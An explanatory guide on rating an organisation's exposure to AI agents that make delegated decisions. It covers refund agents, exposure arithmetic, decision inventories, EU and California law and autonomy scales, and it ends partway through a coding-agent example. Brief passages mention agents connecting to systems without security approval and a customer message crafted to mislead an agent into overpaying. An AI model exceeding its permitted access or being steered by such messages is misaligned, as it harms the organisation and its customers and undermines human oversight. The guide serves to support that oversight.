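# Rating an organisation's exposure to delegated AI decision-making

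## What an assessment of delegated AI decisions rates

Organisations now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make choices that employees used to make, such as whether to pay an insurance claim or which job applicants to interview. An assessment of delegated AI decisions rates how much harm this could cause to the organisation or the people it deals with. The practice comes from ordinary risk management, where an assessor works out what could go wrong with an activity, how often and how badly, and then decides what safeguards it needs. AI complicates the work, mainly because two organisations can give the same software very different amounts of freedom to act.

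### A refund agent

An online shop might use an AI system to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The system reads the message, looks up the order, checks the request against the shop's returns rules and, if it finds that the customer is entitled to a refund, sends the money. The shop requires a member of staff to approve any refund over £100 before the system sends it.

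The shop has delegated both the choice and the power to carry it out, since the agent can issue refunds below the limit without a person's approval. As the trade publication CMSWire points out in *When AI Agents Can Act, Permission Rules Are the New Guardrails*, a business can let an agent recommend a refund without letting it release the funds. The shop has also given up a chance to notice mistakes, which it may not have considered. A clerk who handles refunds by hand sees when the rules produce an odd result, or when forty people complain about the same kettle. Once the clerk stops reading the requests, the shop has to arrange for someone else to check for such problems.

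The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, uses a refund agent as an example in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). What a customer is owed depends on several rules: the Consumer Rights Act 2015 if the goods are faulty, a set of 2013 regulations if the customer has changed their mind, and any extra rights in the shop's own terms, such as an extended returns period. In the CMA's example of a fault, the agent sometimes ignores the extended period and refuses customers who have a good claim. The £100 limit does not prevent these refusals. It caps what the shop loses on a wrong payment, but a refusal involves no payment, so it never reaches the member of staff, however expensive the item was.

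### Agents, authority and autonomy

The refund system is an AI agent by most definitions, though people in the field do not agree on what the term means. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead describes features that agents commonly share. They plan, decide and act with some independence, taking several steps towards a goal that a user has set. IMDA is mainly concerned with agents that use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to choose the steps, and software "tools" to carry them out. The refund system's tools are the order database and the payment system.

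An assessment can proceed without the definition because it rates delegated decisions. A delegated decision is a choice affecting people, money or systems that an AI system makes, or in practice settles, on an organisation's behalf. For example, a program that only scores job applicants has no tools and sends no letters, but if the recruiters interview whoever it scores highest, it has in practice settled who gets an interview.

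Three further terms describe how much the organisation has handed over. Capability is what a system can technically do. Decision authority is what it may decide or do without someone else's approval. The refund agent, for example, may refuse refunds of any size and make payments of up to £100. Autonomy is how far the system works without a person directing, approving or stopping it, and assessors usually express it as a level on a scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a good deal if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

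Capability, permission and consequence can each change while the other two stay the same. In the refund case, if the shop's supplier switches to a better language model, the agent misreads fewer messages, but the limit and the stakes stay the same. If the shop instead starts letting the agent send refunds that it could previously only recommend, the agent's capability is the same and a mistaken £60 refund still costs £60, but someone is less likely to stop the mistake. If a seller of blood-pressure monitors adopts the same agent with the same limit, the consequence changes, because a wrong refusal now leaves a customer with a faulty monitor and perhaps no money for another.

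IMDA separates autonomy from "action-space", its term for the range of actions open to an agent, but action-space combines authority and capability. It is useful to separate these because an agent may be able to do more than it is allowed to do. The two shops both authorise their agent to pay out up to £100. If that limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent can still pay out £5,000, and may do so when it misunderstands a request or when a customer writes a message designed to mislead it. If the payment system rejects anything over £100, the agent cannot exceed the limit.

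Three terms describe human involvement in a decision. With a human in the loop, a person approves each case before it takes effect, as the shop's staff do for large refunds. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene; the shop would have this if small refunds waited an hour in a queue that a supervisor could halt. With humans out of the loop, nobody reviews the act or can stop it before it takes effect. Not everyone uses the terms this strictly. The CMA tells businesses to keep "a human in the loop" and, for refunds, asks that someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. A weekly review of that kind is worth having because it can expose a faulty rule and shorten the time it does damage. But it does not stop any individual refund, so by the strict definition the small refunds have no human in the loop.

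### From a mistake to a rating

Exposure is the harm that an organisation stands to cause or suffer through its delegated decisions, given how many there are, how often they are wrong, how many errors review stops, and what the remaining ones cost. In its simplest form:

exposure = decisions × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × average cost of an error

The catch rate is the share of errors that human review stops before they take effect. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 requests a month and gets 2% of them wrong. In 1,000 cases it proposes a refund above the limit, and a member of staff decides. Its decisions on the other 9,000, which are small refunds and refusals, take effect at once. That gives 20 errors in the reviewed group and 180 in the unreviewed one. If staff catch 12 of the 20, they stop 60% of the errors in the cases they review but only 6% of all the agent's errors. If an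 uncaught error costs someone £300 on average in the reviewed group and £40 in the other, the month's exposure is 8 × £300 plus 180 × £40, or £9,600.

Inherent risk is the risk before controls, here £13,200, and residual risk is what remains after them, here £9,600. Few assessors have figures this good. They usually judge likelihood and severity on short scales and place the result in a risk tier, a category such as low, medium or high to which the organisation attaches controls. In its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, JPMorgan Chase says firms carry out the assessment to determine which controls a given agentic system needs.

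An average also hides how software fails. A tired clerk makes scattered mistakes, but an agent that ignores the extended returns period may wrongly refuse every customer who relies on it. The CMA therefore asks for especially quick fixes where an agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable people. IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine risk, along with the scope of an agent's actions and its autonomy. The shop can refund a wrongly refused customer next week and apologise, but it cannot remedy a wiped database that way.

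### Who asks for a rating

The most obvious user of an assessment is the risk officer, who needs a result for each deployment that is detailed enough to decide whether to lower a refund limit or hire another reviewer. The board needs less detail. It wants to know where the organisation as a whole could be seriously harmed, and whether its total exposure is more than it has agreed to accept.

According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in UK finance, expects firms to show how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create, and which controls manage those risks in real time and under stress. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and two other UK regulators jointly stated that an agent's autonomy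 does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. The CMA treats an agent's conduct like an employee's, and breaches of consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

An organisation that buys an agent from a supplier is still responsible for the agent's decisions, so it has a reason to want a rating before it signs. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which a third-party body would issue to developers to describe how an agent behaves. The shop could learn from such a certificate how often the agent stops to ask, but not how a wrong refusal affects its customers, because that depends on what the shop sells and the limit it sets. An insurer would also have to use the rating to estimate the expected loss in a year and how much a single bad event could cost.

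These needs differ most over whether to rate a system or an organisation. A rating of the refund agent covers one system in one use. The shop may also have an agent that changes its website code and a program that screens applicants, and averaging the three ratings would obscure a dangerous system if the other two were harmless. An average also ignores volume, since an agent that decides ten cases a day can be in the same tier as one that decides ten thousand. Systems can also fail together. If the shop runs all of them on one supplier's model, a bad update reaches them all on the same day. The FCA's *Mills Review* expects risk to shift from harm within one firm towards system-wide harm as firms and consumers delegate more.

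### How much organisations delegate

The best recent data come from UK finance. For the Bank of England's fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (26 October 2026), conducted with the FCA, 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that about 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year.

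| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares overlap because a firm can run several kinds of agent. The bottom row represents about two firms. Agents that write to customers automatically were in use at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned deployments. For agents that execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, the figure was at most 9%, even including deployments planned for the coming year. The refund agent does what these firms are most reluctant to delegate, even though it looks ordinary.

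Legal 500 notes that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The largest respondents also weigh heavily in any count of systems. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), reports that the top ten accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms rated highly material. More important for an assessment, the survey's percentages of firms do not show how many decisions each agent makes. They also rely on the firms' own descriptions of who decides, so an agent described as supporting a human decision may be making it in practice.

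### Two tests of a rating

For any rating of this kind, another assessor given the same facts should reach the same rating, and the deployments rated higher should be the ones that cause more harm.

Getting assessors to agree is harder than it sounds. The refund agent executes actions within predefined rules and needs human approval for certain actions, so it fits two rows of the survey's table. A firm filling in a questionnaire can tick both, but assessors who must choose one level may choose differently. They may also disagree about the £100 limit. An assessor who counts it as a control must work out the inherent risk as though the agent could pay any sum, while one who treats it as part of the design will arrive at a much lower figure. Even the word "agent" is used inconsistently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, observe that researchers apply it to a system that merely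 invokes tools, to one that pursues a goal over many steps and to one that adapts over time, although each needs a different evaluation. They are concerned with the reproducibility of research, but an organisation that asks two departments to list and rate their "agents" can expect the same confusion.

Counting how often two assessors match overstates their agreement when most deployments fall in one tier. Suppose each assessor puts 80 of 100 deployments in the low tier, 15 in the medium and 5 in the high. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still match on 66.5% of cases on average (0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Assessors who match on 80 of 100 cases then score (0.80 − 0.665) / (1 − 0.665), or 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.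 Assessors in finance should expect this kind of imbalance between tiers because so few firms report broad autonomy.

Agreement between assessors doesn't show that a rating predicts harm. Two assessors could rate every system by its supplier's name and agree completely, yet learn nothing about harm. Testing prediction requires comparing the tiers with what later went wrong, per decision. If high-tier deployments made 3 harmful errors in 1,000 decisions and low-tier ones made 30 in a million, the low tier had more errors, but the high tier's error rate was a hundred times greater. Failure reports seldom include the denominator, which is the number of deployments, decisions or hours from which the failures came. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. That should improve the count of failures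 in UK finance, but firms would have to supply the number of decisions.

Controls also make the comparison harder to interpret. If the shop puts its riskiest refunds in the high tier, where a person reviews them carefully, those refunds may cause less harm than the small ones that nobody checks. The assessor's rating of inherent risk would then seem wrong when compared with the harm figures, even though it was correct. A fair test therefore compares ratings of inherent risk with the errors the agent makes before review, and ratings of residual risk with the harm that occurs despite the controls.

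## Listing the decisions that have been delegated

An assessor needs a list of the decisions the organisation has delegated to AI before rating any of them. A decision missing from the list gets no rating, and probably no limit or reviewer either. Before making the list, the assessor has to decide what counts as one entry.

### What counts as one entry

The list could consist of models, products, agents, workflows or types of decision. A list of models is a poor basis for a rating, although it is short and shows which systems a supplier's bad update would affect. The online shop might use one language model both to handle refunds and to score job applicants. A customer wrongly refused a refund loses the price of a kettle, while an applicant wrongly scored may lose a job, and different staff, if any, check the two outputs. A single entry for the model would need one figure for the harm an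 error causes and one catch rate, and neither figure would be accurate for both uses, so each type of decision needs its own entry.

Types of decision make the best entries because each type has its own error rate, review process and consequences. A list of products matches the contracts, but one recruitment package may copy CVs into a database, rank the applicants and schedule interviews, and only the ranking is likely to determine who gets a job. A list of agents leaves out programs that only produce scores. A list of workflows would include those programs, but a single workflow such as recruitment can cover several decisions with different stakes.

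The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) separate uses in much the same way. An employer that uses monitoring software both to assign work and to choose whom to demote may send staff one notice about it, but the notice must give the required information for each use.

The assessor must also decide how finely to divide the decisions. The refund agent pays small refunds, proposes large ones and refuses claims. These need three entries because the limit, the reviewer and the consequences of a mistake differ. Dividing them further by product, such as kettles and toasters, would add nothing. California's rule for grouping is workable. It lets a business use one risk assessment for similar activities that present similar risks to privacy, such as a toy seller's birthday and November mailings.

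Listing agents that work together as separate entries can make them look safer than they are. Suppose the shop replaces its refund agent with three. One reads the customer's message, another applies the returns rules, and the third sends the money. The agent that reads messages cannot pay anyone, and the one that pays does not judge the claim. Each would get a low rating alone. Together they pay refunds that nobody checks, and if the first misreads a message, the others act on the mistake.

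Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe an ExxonMobil system in which a "supervisor" agent passes requests about gaps in drilling data to four specialist agents. They placed each specialist on the third of five capability levels. They placed the whole system on the fourth because, when asked to find and fix gaps, it locates them, diagnoses the cause and starts a repair job. ExxonMobil still has a person approve consequential repairs because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The levels are the company's own judgements, and Zheng and colleagues leave measuring how much such judgements vary to future work. Their reason for rating the system as a whole still holds, because no single specialist could have done the full job.

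The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the same principle to the EU AI Act. The Commission treats linked systems, including agents, as one system if together they have a material influence on a decision about someone. Otherwise a developer could escape the rules by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless. A clerical component can stay outside if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the examination of individual cases. The shop would make one inventory entry for each refund decision and name the three agents under it.

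### Where to look

Few organisations keep a record of the decisions they have delegated, so the assessor has to compile the list from records kept for other reasons.

Procurement records are the easiest place to start. Contracts and invoices identify the suppliers, and the business case for a purchase often describes what the software was meant to decide. These records omit free tools, software the organisation built itself, and anything a supplier added after the sale.

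Access credentials are better for finding agents that act. An agent that changes orders or sends payments needs a login, often a service account (a login for a program instead of a person). Listing these accounts and what each can change shows the assessor which systems an agent can reach, including any that nobody meant it to use. This happens often enough to justify the search. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, about a quarter of whom had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval. The search will miss an agent that runs under an employee's own login. It will also miss a program that only displays a score, because such a program changes nothing in any other system.

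Network logs show which computers contact the suppliers of AI models, and the suppliers' bills show how heavily each department uses the models. Both help to estimate volume, but they seldom show what a department uses the models to decide, and neither covers models that run on a laptop.

Interviews with process owners, the managers responsible for work such as lending or returns, fill that gap. It helps to ask about the decision before mentioning AI. A manager who might honestly answer no to "do you use AI to make decisions?" may describe a ranked list when asked how staff choose whom to interview and what they look at first. The assessor should also ask the people who do the work, because their manager may not know about the shortcuts they take.

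Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how many decisions both have missed. Suppose the search of credentials finds 30 delegated decisions and the interviews find 40, with 20 appearing in both. The interviews found two thirds of the decisions already known from the credentials. If they found two thirds of all decisions, the total is 60, and since the two searches together found 50, about 10 are missing. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations. The method assumes that decisions missed by one search are no more likely than the rest to be missed by the second. Decisions that a recruiter delegates through a private chatbot account are likely to escape both, so the true number missing is probably higher.

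### AI that nobody ordered

An organisation can start delegating decisions to AI without buying anything new. For example, the supplier of a recruitment database bought years ago may add a feature that lists "best matches" at the top of the screen, and recruiters may then open only the first ten applications. This change involves no new contract or login, so someone has to read suppliers' release notes and check the settings after updates to catch it. A new contract can require the supplier to give notice of new AI features and leave them off until the customer accepts them. In California, if a supplier's system was trained on personal information and makes significant decisions, the supplier must give the buyer any facts it has that the buyer needs for its own risk assessment.

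Staff also adopt tools without approval. A recruiter might paste forty CVs into a general chatbot and ask which five people to interview. Expense claims and network logs may reveal a chatbot subscription, but staff are more likely to disclose this use if they don't expect to be punished for it. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, states that an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can become a "provider" under the AI Act. It then takes on duties meant for developers, including technical documentation, a conformity assessment and registration in an EU database.

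An organisation with agents already running can act before it finishes the list. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Help Net Security that organisations should start with the agent that can access data they must not lose, and limit it to the three or four things it needs to do. This is sensible advice about what to fix first, but the organisation still needs the rest of the list to work out its total exposure.

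### What an entry contains

The table shows an entry for the shop's refusals, assuming that the agent refuses 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly requests.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refuse a customer's request for a refund |
| People affected | Customers returning goods, including those who rely on the extended returns period |
| Number per year | 24,000 |
| Systems reached | Order database, customer email, payment system |
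| Permitted actions | Read orders, send refusals, close requests |
| Limits | None; the £100 limit covers payments only |
| Named owner | Head of customer service |
| Reviewer | Nobody before the refusal takes effect; a supervisor reads a sample each week |
| Way to stop it | The duty manager disables the agent's account and staff take over the requests |
| Way to undo it | Reopen the request and pay, once staff have found the customers affected |

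The payment system appears under "systems reached" because the agent's login gives access to it, even though a refusal never uses it. Comparing that row with the permitted actions shows where the agent could do more than the shop allows. The number per year is used in the exposure calculation and later as the denominator for a failure rate.

The description of the decision has to be specific. In a California risk assessment, a business may not give its purpose as "to improve our services". It must record roughly how many people's data it will process, the system's logic and limitations, and how it will use the output to decide. California requires a review at least every three years, but an agent's model, supplier and limits may all change within a year. The business must also update the assessment within 45 days of a material change, such as one that makes a safeguard less effective, which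 is a more useful rule for agents.

Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved a use should own its results, while the head of information security should own the limits on access and the means of stopping it. At the shop, that could leave the head of customer service responsible for an agent that only the security team can switch off. Ownership is easy to leave vague, so the entry should name both owners and include who can act outside working hours.

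### When a score counts as the decision

Many systems produce only a score or a recommendation, and an employee signs the decision. Laws differ by place on whether the score counts as the decision. Suppose a credit agency scores loan applicants for a bank, and 100 of every 1,000 score below the bank's threshold. A loan officer signs every decision and refuses 97 of those 100.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in deciding whether to contract with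 someone. Before the ruling, the agency could argue that it only supplied a score, and the lender that a person made the decision, so that Article 22 applied to neither.

The Court relied partly on the referring German court's finding that a poor SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court was also concerned that, if the score did not count as an automated decision, people could lose their right to meaningful information about the logic behind it.

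The agency must comply with Article 22 as well as the lender, according to Boardman in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* notes that the Court read the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

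With 97 refusals for every 100 low scores, the agency in the example very probably falls under Article 22. The Court set no percentage, however, and the bank could easily calculate the wrong one. If its officers approved all 900 applicants above the threshold and refused only 70 of the 100 below it, they would agree with the score in 97% of all cases, but a low score would lead to refusal only 70% of the time, which is hard to describe as almost always. The judgment also concerned a score that one firm supplied to another. Applying it to a bank's own score would extend it, though the applicant's position would be much the same.

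Under the EU AI Act, the officer's role makes almost no difference. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in the Act's Annex III, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3), in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

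- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

Data Protection Report lists software that extracts information from CVs as exempt, and software that ranks the applicants as high-risk. The credit score cannot be exempt, because Article 6(3) denies the exemption to any system that profiles people, and profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's economic situation. The score would be high-risk even if the officers ignored it half the time. The European Commission's draft guidelines say that a provider cannot avoid the classification just by requiring human involvement, and that a score counts even when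 a different firm uses it. The draft leaves out scores for companies, systems mainly for detecting fraud, and credit for non-essential purposes such as holidays.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. A scoring system already in use by then falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

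California's test depends on what the officer does. Its regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, including lending, must comply with the rules on that technology by 1 January 2027. The term covers technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

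Loan officers who read the applicant's payslips, understand the score and can approve a loan despite a low score meet this test, even if they refuse 97 of the 100 low scorers. If they see only the score and click "refuse", the technology has substantially replaced them, and the bank must give applicants a notice and, with some exceptions, a chance to opt out. The bank would first have to check that the rules cover its data, since the underlying California statute exempts some information covered by federal laws on financial privacy and credit reporting.

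The California Privacy Protection Agency had considered a wider test. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered a score that a human reviewer uses as a "primary factor", which would probably have included this one however carefully the officers worked. The agency defended the final definition by saying that it addresses use without human involvement, which carries a higher risk.

The bank should list the score as a delegated decision whichever law applies, because in practice it determines the outcome for nearly everyone below the threshold. In the reviewer field, "Loan officer, sees payslips and bank statements, may approve against the score" gives a lawyer enough to start applying California's test, while "Human review" is too vague. Once the bank has measured how often officers override a low score, it can add that figure.

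## Assigning an autonomy level

The inventory records what each system may do and who reviews it. The assessor can use those fields to give every entry an autonomy level, so that a risk officer doesn't have to reread both entries to compare a refund agent with a program that scores job applicants. This is a stated level, based on permissions and procedures that staff might not follow. The same agent can rank near the top of one autonomy scale and in the middle of another.

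### Where the scales come from

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, sets out ten ways to divide work between an operator and the computer controlling an underwater machine. At level 1, the person makes every decision. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it announces the action in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts alone, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person. Current scales retain the step from level 5 to level 6 as the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

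A single scale of autonomy works badly when a computer does only part of a job. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A program that scores job applicants does most of the analysis but takes no action, while the refund agent performs all four when the refund is small.

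The best-known autonomy scale is for cars and comes from the engineering standards body SAE International. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) summarises its six levels, which run from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car helps with both steering and acceleration. At level 3 it drives itself but relies on a person as the fallback, and at level 4 the system provides its own fallback. Level 5 removes the limits on where the car can operate. Some crash records distinguish between these levels, which gives the scale a practical advantage over newer ones. But the levels transfer poorly to office software, because a car has one main task and one driver, while an AI agent that handles refunds takes several kinds of action under different rules.

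### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines each level by what the user does. Its example agent has the same model, tools and request at every level, and only the user's role changes. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level and role | What happens in the example | Control the user must have | Systems placed here in June 2025 |
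|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Starting or approving each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2. Collaborator | They share a plan and divide the tasks | Taking over the agent's work at any point | OpenAI Operator |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, asking for the user's views | Giving detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
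| 4. Approver | The agent asks only for passwords, confirmations or help with a blockage | Approving consequential actions and setting when the agent must ask | Devin, SWE Agent |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | An emergency off-switch | The AI Scientist, Voyager |

Assessors are most likely to struggle with the boundary between levels 3 and 4, because the agent contacts the user at both. What the agent asks helps to separate them. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, while a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it. The refund agent is at level 4 because it decides what a customer is owed and asks staff only to approve payments over £100.

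Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, including another AI agent, which can cause problems in an organisation. Under this definition, the customer is the refund agent's user. If the shop replaced the staff member who approves large refunds with a second agent, the refund agent would still have an approver, but no person would see the payment. An assessor who adopts the five roles should count as users only people who act for the organisation and have the authority to refuse.

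### Four degrees of consent

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a shorter scale that descends from work in aviation. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) defines four degrees of "action autonomy", each of which the shop can illustrate:

- **None:** the system cannot act on its output, and a person uses or ignores it. The applicant-scoring program belongs here.
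- **Low:** the system acts if a person agrees, as with refunds over £100.
- **Medium:** the system acts unless a person vetoes the action. Small refunds would qualify if a supervisor could halt them before payment.
- **High:** the system acts without human involvement, as the agent now does with small refunds and refusals.

These degrees suit an inventory of decisions because the assessor can apply them to one type of action at a time. They are weakest at the bottom of the scale. For example, a bank's credit score has no action autonomy, even if loan officers nearly always follow it, so the assessor has to record its influence separately.

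### Rating capability apart from permission

Many definitions of autonomy confuse what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, found that legal definitions consistently confuse a model's capability with the design of the agent around it. Among researchers, Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, while Feng and colleagues treat it as something the designer chooses. An assessor using Lassiter and Bent's definition would give the refund agent the same rating whether its limit was £100 or £10,000.

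Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, avoid the problem by giving each system two ratings.

| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called, such as recognising a pattern | Carry out a single task when a person calls it ("hands on") |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Recommend, while people carry everything out ("instructions on") |
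| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person has defined | Carry out multi-step work under supervision ("eyes on") |
| 4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step ("mind on") |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes | Act within policies that people set in advance ("mind off") |

At A3, an action needs a person's approval unless the organisation can reverse it or has some other way to limit the harm. At A4, the agent may take irreversible actions without supervision. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

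The company reaches the allowed level as follows:

1. Rate the capability of the whole system from C1 to C5, using behaviour that assessors can observe.
2. Treat the allowed level with the same number as the ceiling. A C4 system may go no higher than A4.
3. Ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether the organisation can reverse the actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. ExxonMobil uses its existing risk questionnaires for this.
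4. If the risk is too high, lower the allowed level and ask again.
5. If the risk is still too high at A1, do not deploy the system in its current form. Redesign it.

ExxonMobil's drilling-data system has capability C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could damage other data or waste a great deal of computing power. A3 was acceptable because staff can check the system's findings against data known to be correct, each specialist agent takes only three or four reasoning steps, and staff can reverse the repairs. Reversing a repair depends on those checks, since staff must first know that it went wrong. Zheng and colleagues say A2, with the system recommending repairs and people running them, would also have been workable. The company could move between A2 and A3 without rating the capability again.

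The other system helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 unstructured reports a year. It searches records, reads technical drawings and calculates equipment sizes. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3 because it sends each question to one specialist agent and doesn't chain several together to pursue a goal. It could run at A3, but the company allows only A2, so it advises and engineers decide. The engineers have no independent source of correct answers to check the system's answers against, and interpreting the reports often takes experience that nobody has written down. If they install equipment of the wrong size in a well, they cannot undo the mistake, and a wrong conclusion could endanger staff.

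ExxonMobil's procedure is the most useful published method for deciding what to permit. However, the allowed level is not evidence that the risk is small, because the company chose it as a control after judging the risk. The field system is limited to A2 because its mistakes would be worse, so an assessor who ranked the two deployments by allowed level would put the more dangerous one lower.

The capability ceiling also works badly for some simple systems. Suppose a bank connects a basic scoring model to a program that refuses every applicant below a threshold. As a pattern-recognition model, it is C1, which permits only A1, where a person calls the system for each task, but no person takes part in these refusals. Assessing the model and the program together doesn't help much, because neither plans anything. On the OECD's scale, the refusals have high autonomy, which is the rating a risk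 officer needs.

### Reading the level from code

All these ratings rely on someone's description of the system. Cihon and colleagues tested whether an assessor could rate an agent by reading the software that directs it, without running it. Reading the software would be cheaper than a live test and could not cause an accident. They score two attributes of impact (actions and environment) and three of oversight.

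| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Runs code, so it can take almost any action software allows |
| Environment | Isolated, with limits on internet access, memory or computing power | Isolated from the machine it runs on | Can reach both the internet and its own machine |
| Orchestration (how agents interact) | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds | No set end |
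| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The trial covered ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three researchers looked for particular settings in the code, such as the one that determines whether an agent asks for human input always, only about stopping, or never. By consensus, they gave eight applications the highest score for actions and seven the highest for environment. Seven never consulted the user in at least the main part of their work. All ten kept logs or gave users some view of what was happening.

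The researchers' separate scores agreed fairly well, with an overall Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters) of 0.64. Kappa was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for the human in the loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and only 0.30 for actions. Cihon and colleagues explain that an agent's possible actions are hard to trace because developers can add their own tools or a second framework.

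The low kappa for actions may be partly due to the lopsided scores. If the individual scores were spread like the consensus ones, two raters choosing at random would match on actions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.30 would mean the raters matched about 78% of the time. The same calculation for orchestration, where the applications split 2, 5 and 3, gives a match rate of about 80%, so the raters may have agreed almost as often on actions as on orchestration. They did less well at picking out the few applications whose actions were restricted, and with only ten applications, a couple of disputed cases would change the kappa considerably.

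An assessor cannot tell from the code alone whether the people using an agent understand what they are approving, or how the agent behaves in circumstances its developers did not foresee. An agent may also reach other systems through connections that look harmless in the code. The human-input setting can mislead too. An AutoGen agent set to "always" ask for input may continue without a human response after a delay if its developer gave it an automatic reply, which moves it from low to medium autonomy on the OECD's scale. In another common arrangement, one agent talks to the user while several others work without any human input, so an assessor who checks for a human in the loop will find one despite the lack of human input to the other agents.

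Feng and colleagues propose testing the agent with a person on standby. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the person begins to approve or reject its actions, then to advise it, and becomes more involved each round until it reaches that rate. The least involvement it needs to do so determines its level. This test captures interactions that code inspection misses, but the result depends on the tasks. An agent that needs no help with easy tasks would rate as level 5 on them but lower on hard ones, with no change to its design. The rating therefore depends partly on capability, although Feng and colleagues want to keep the two separate.

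### One coding agent on three scales

Suppose the shop has an agent that maintains its website. A developer asks it to make the returns page load faster. The agent chooses which files to edit in a working copy of the site and runs tests, then asks the developer for permission to deploy the new version to customers.

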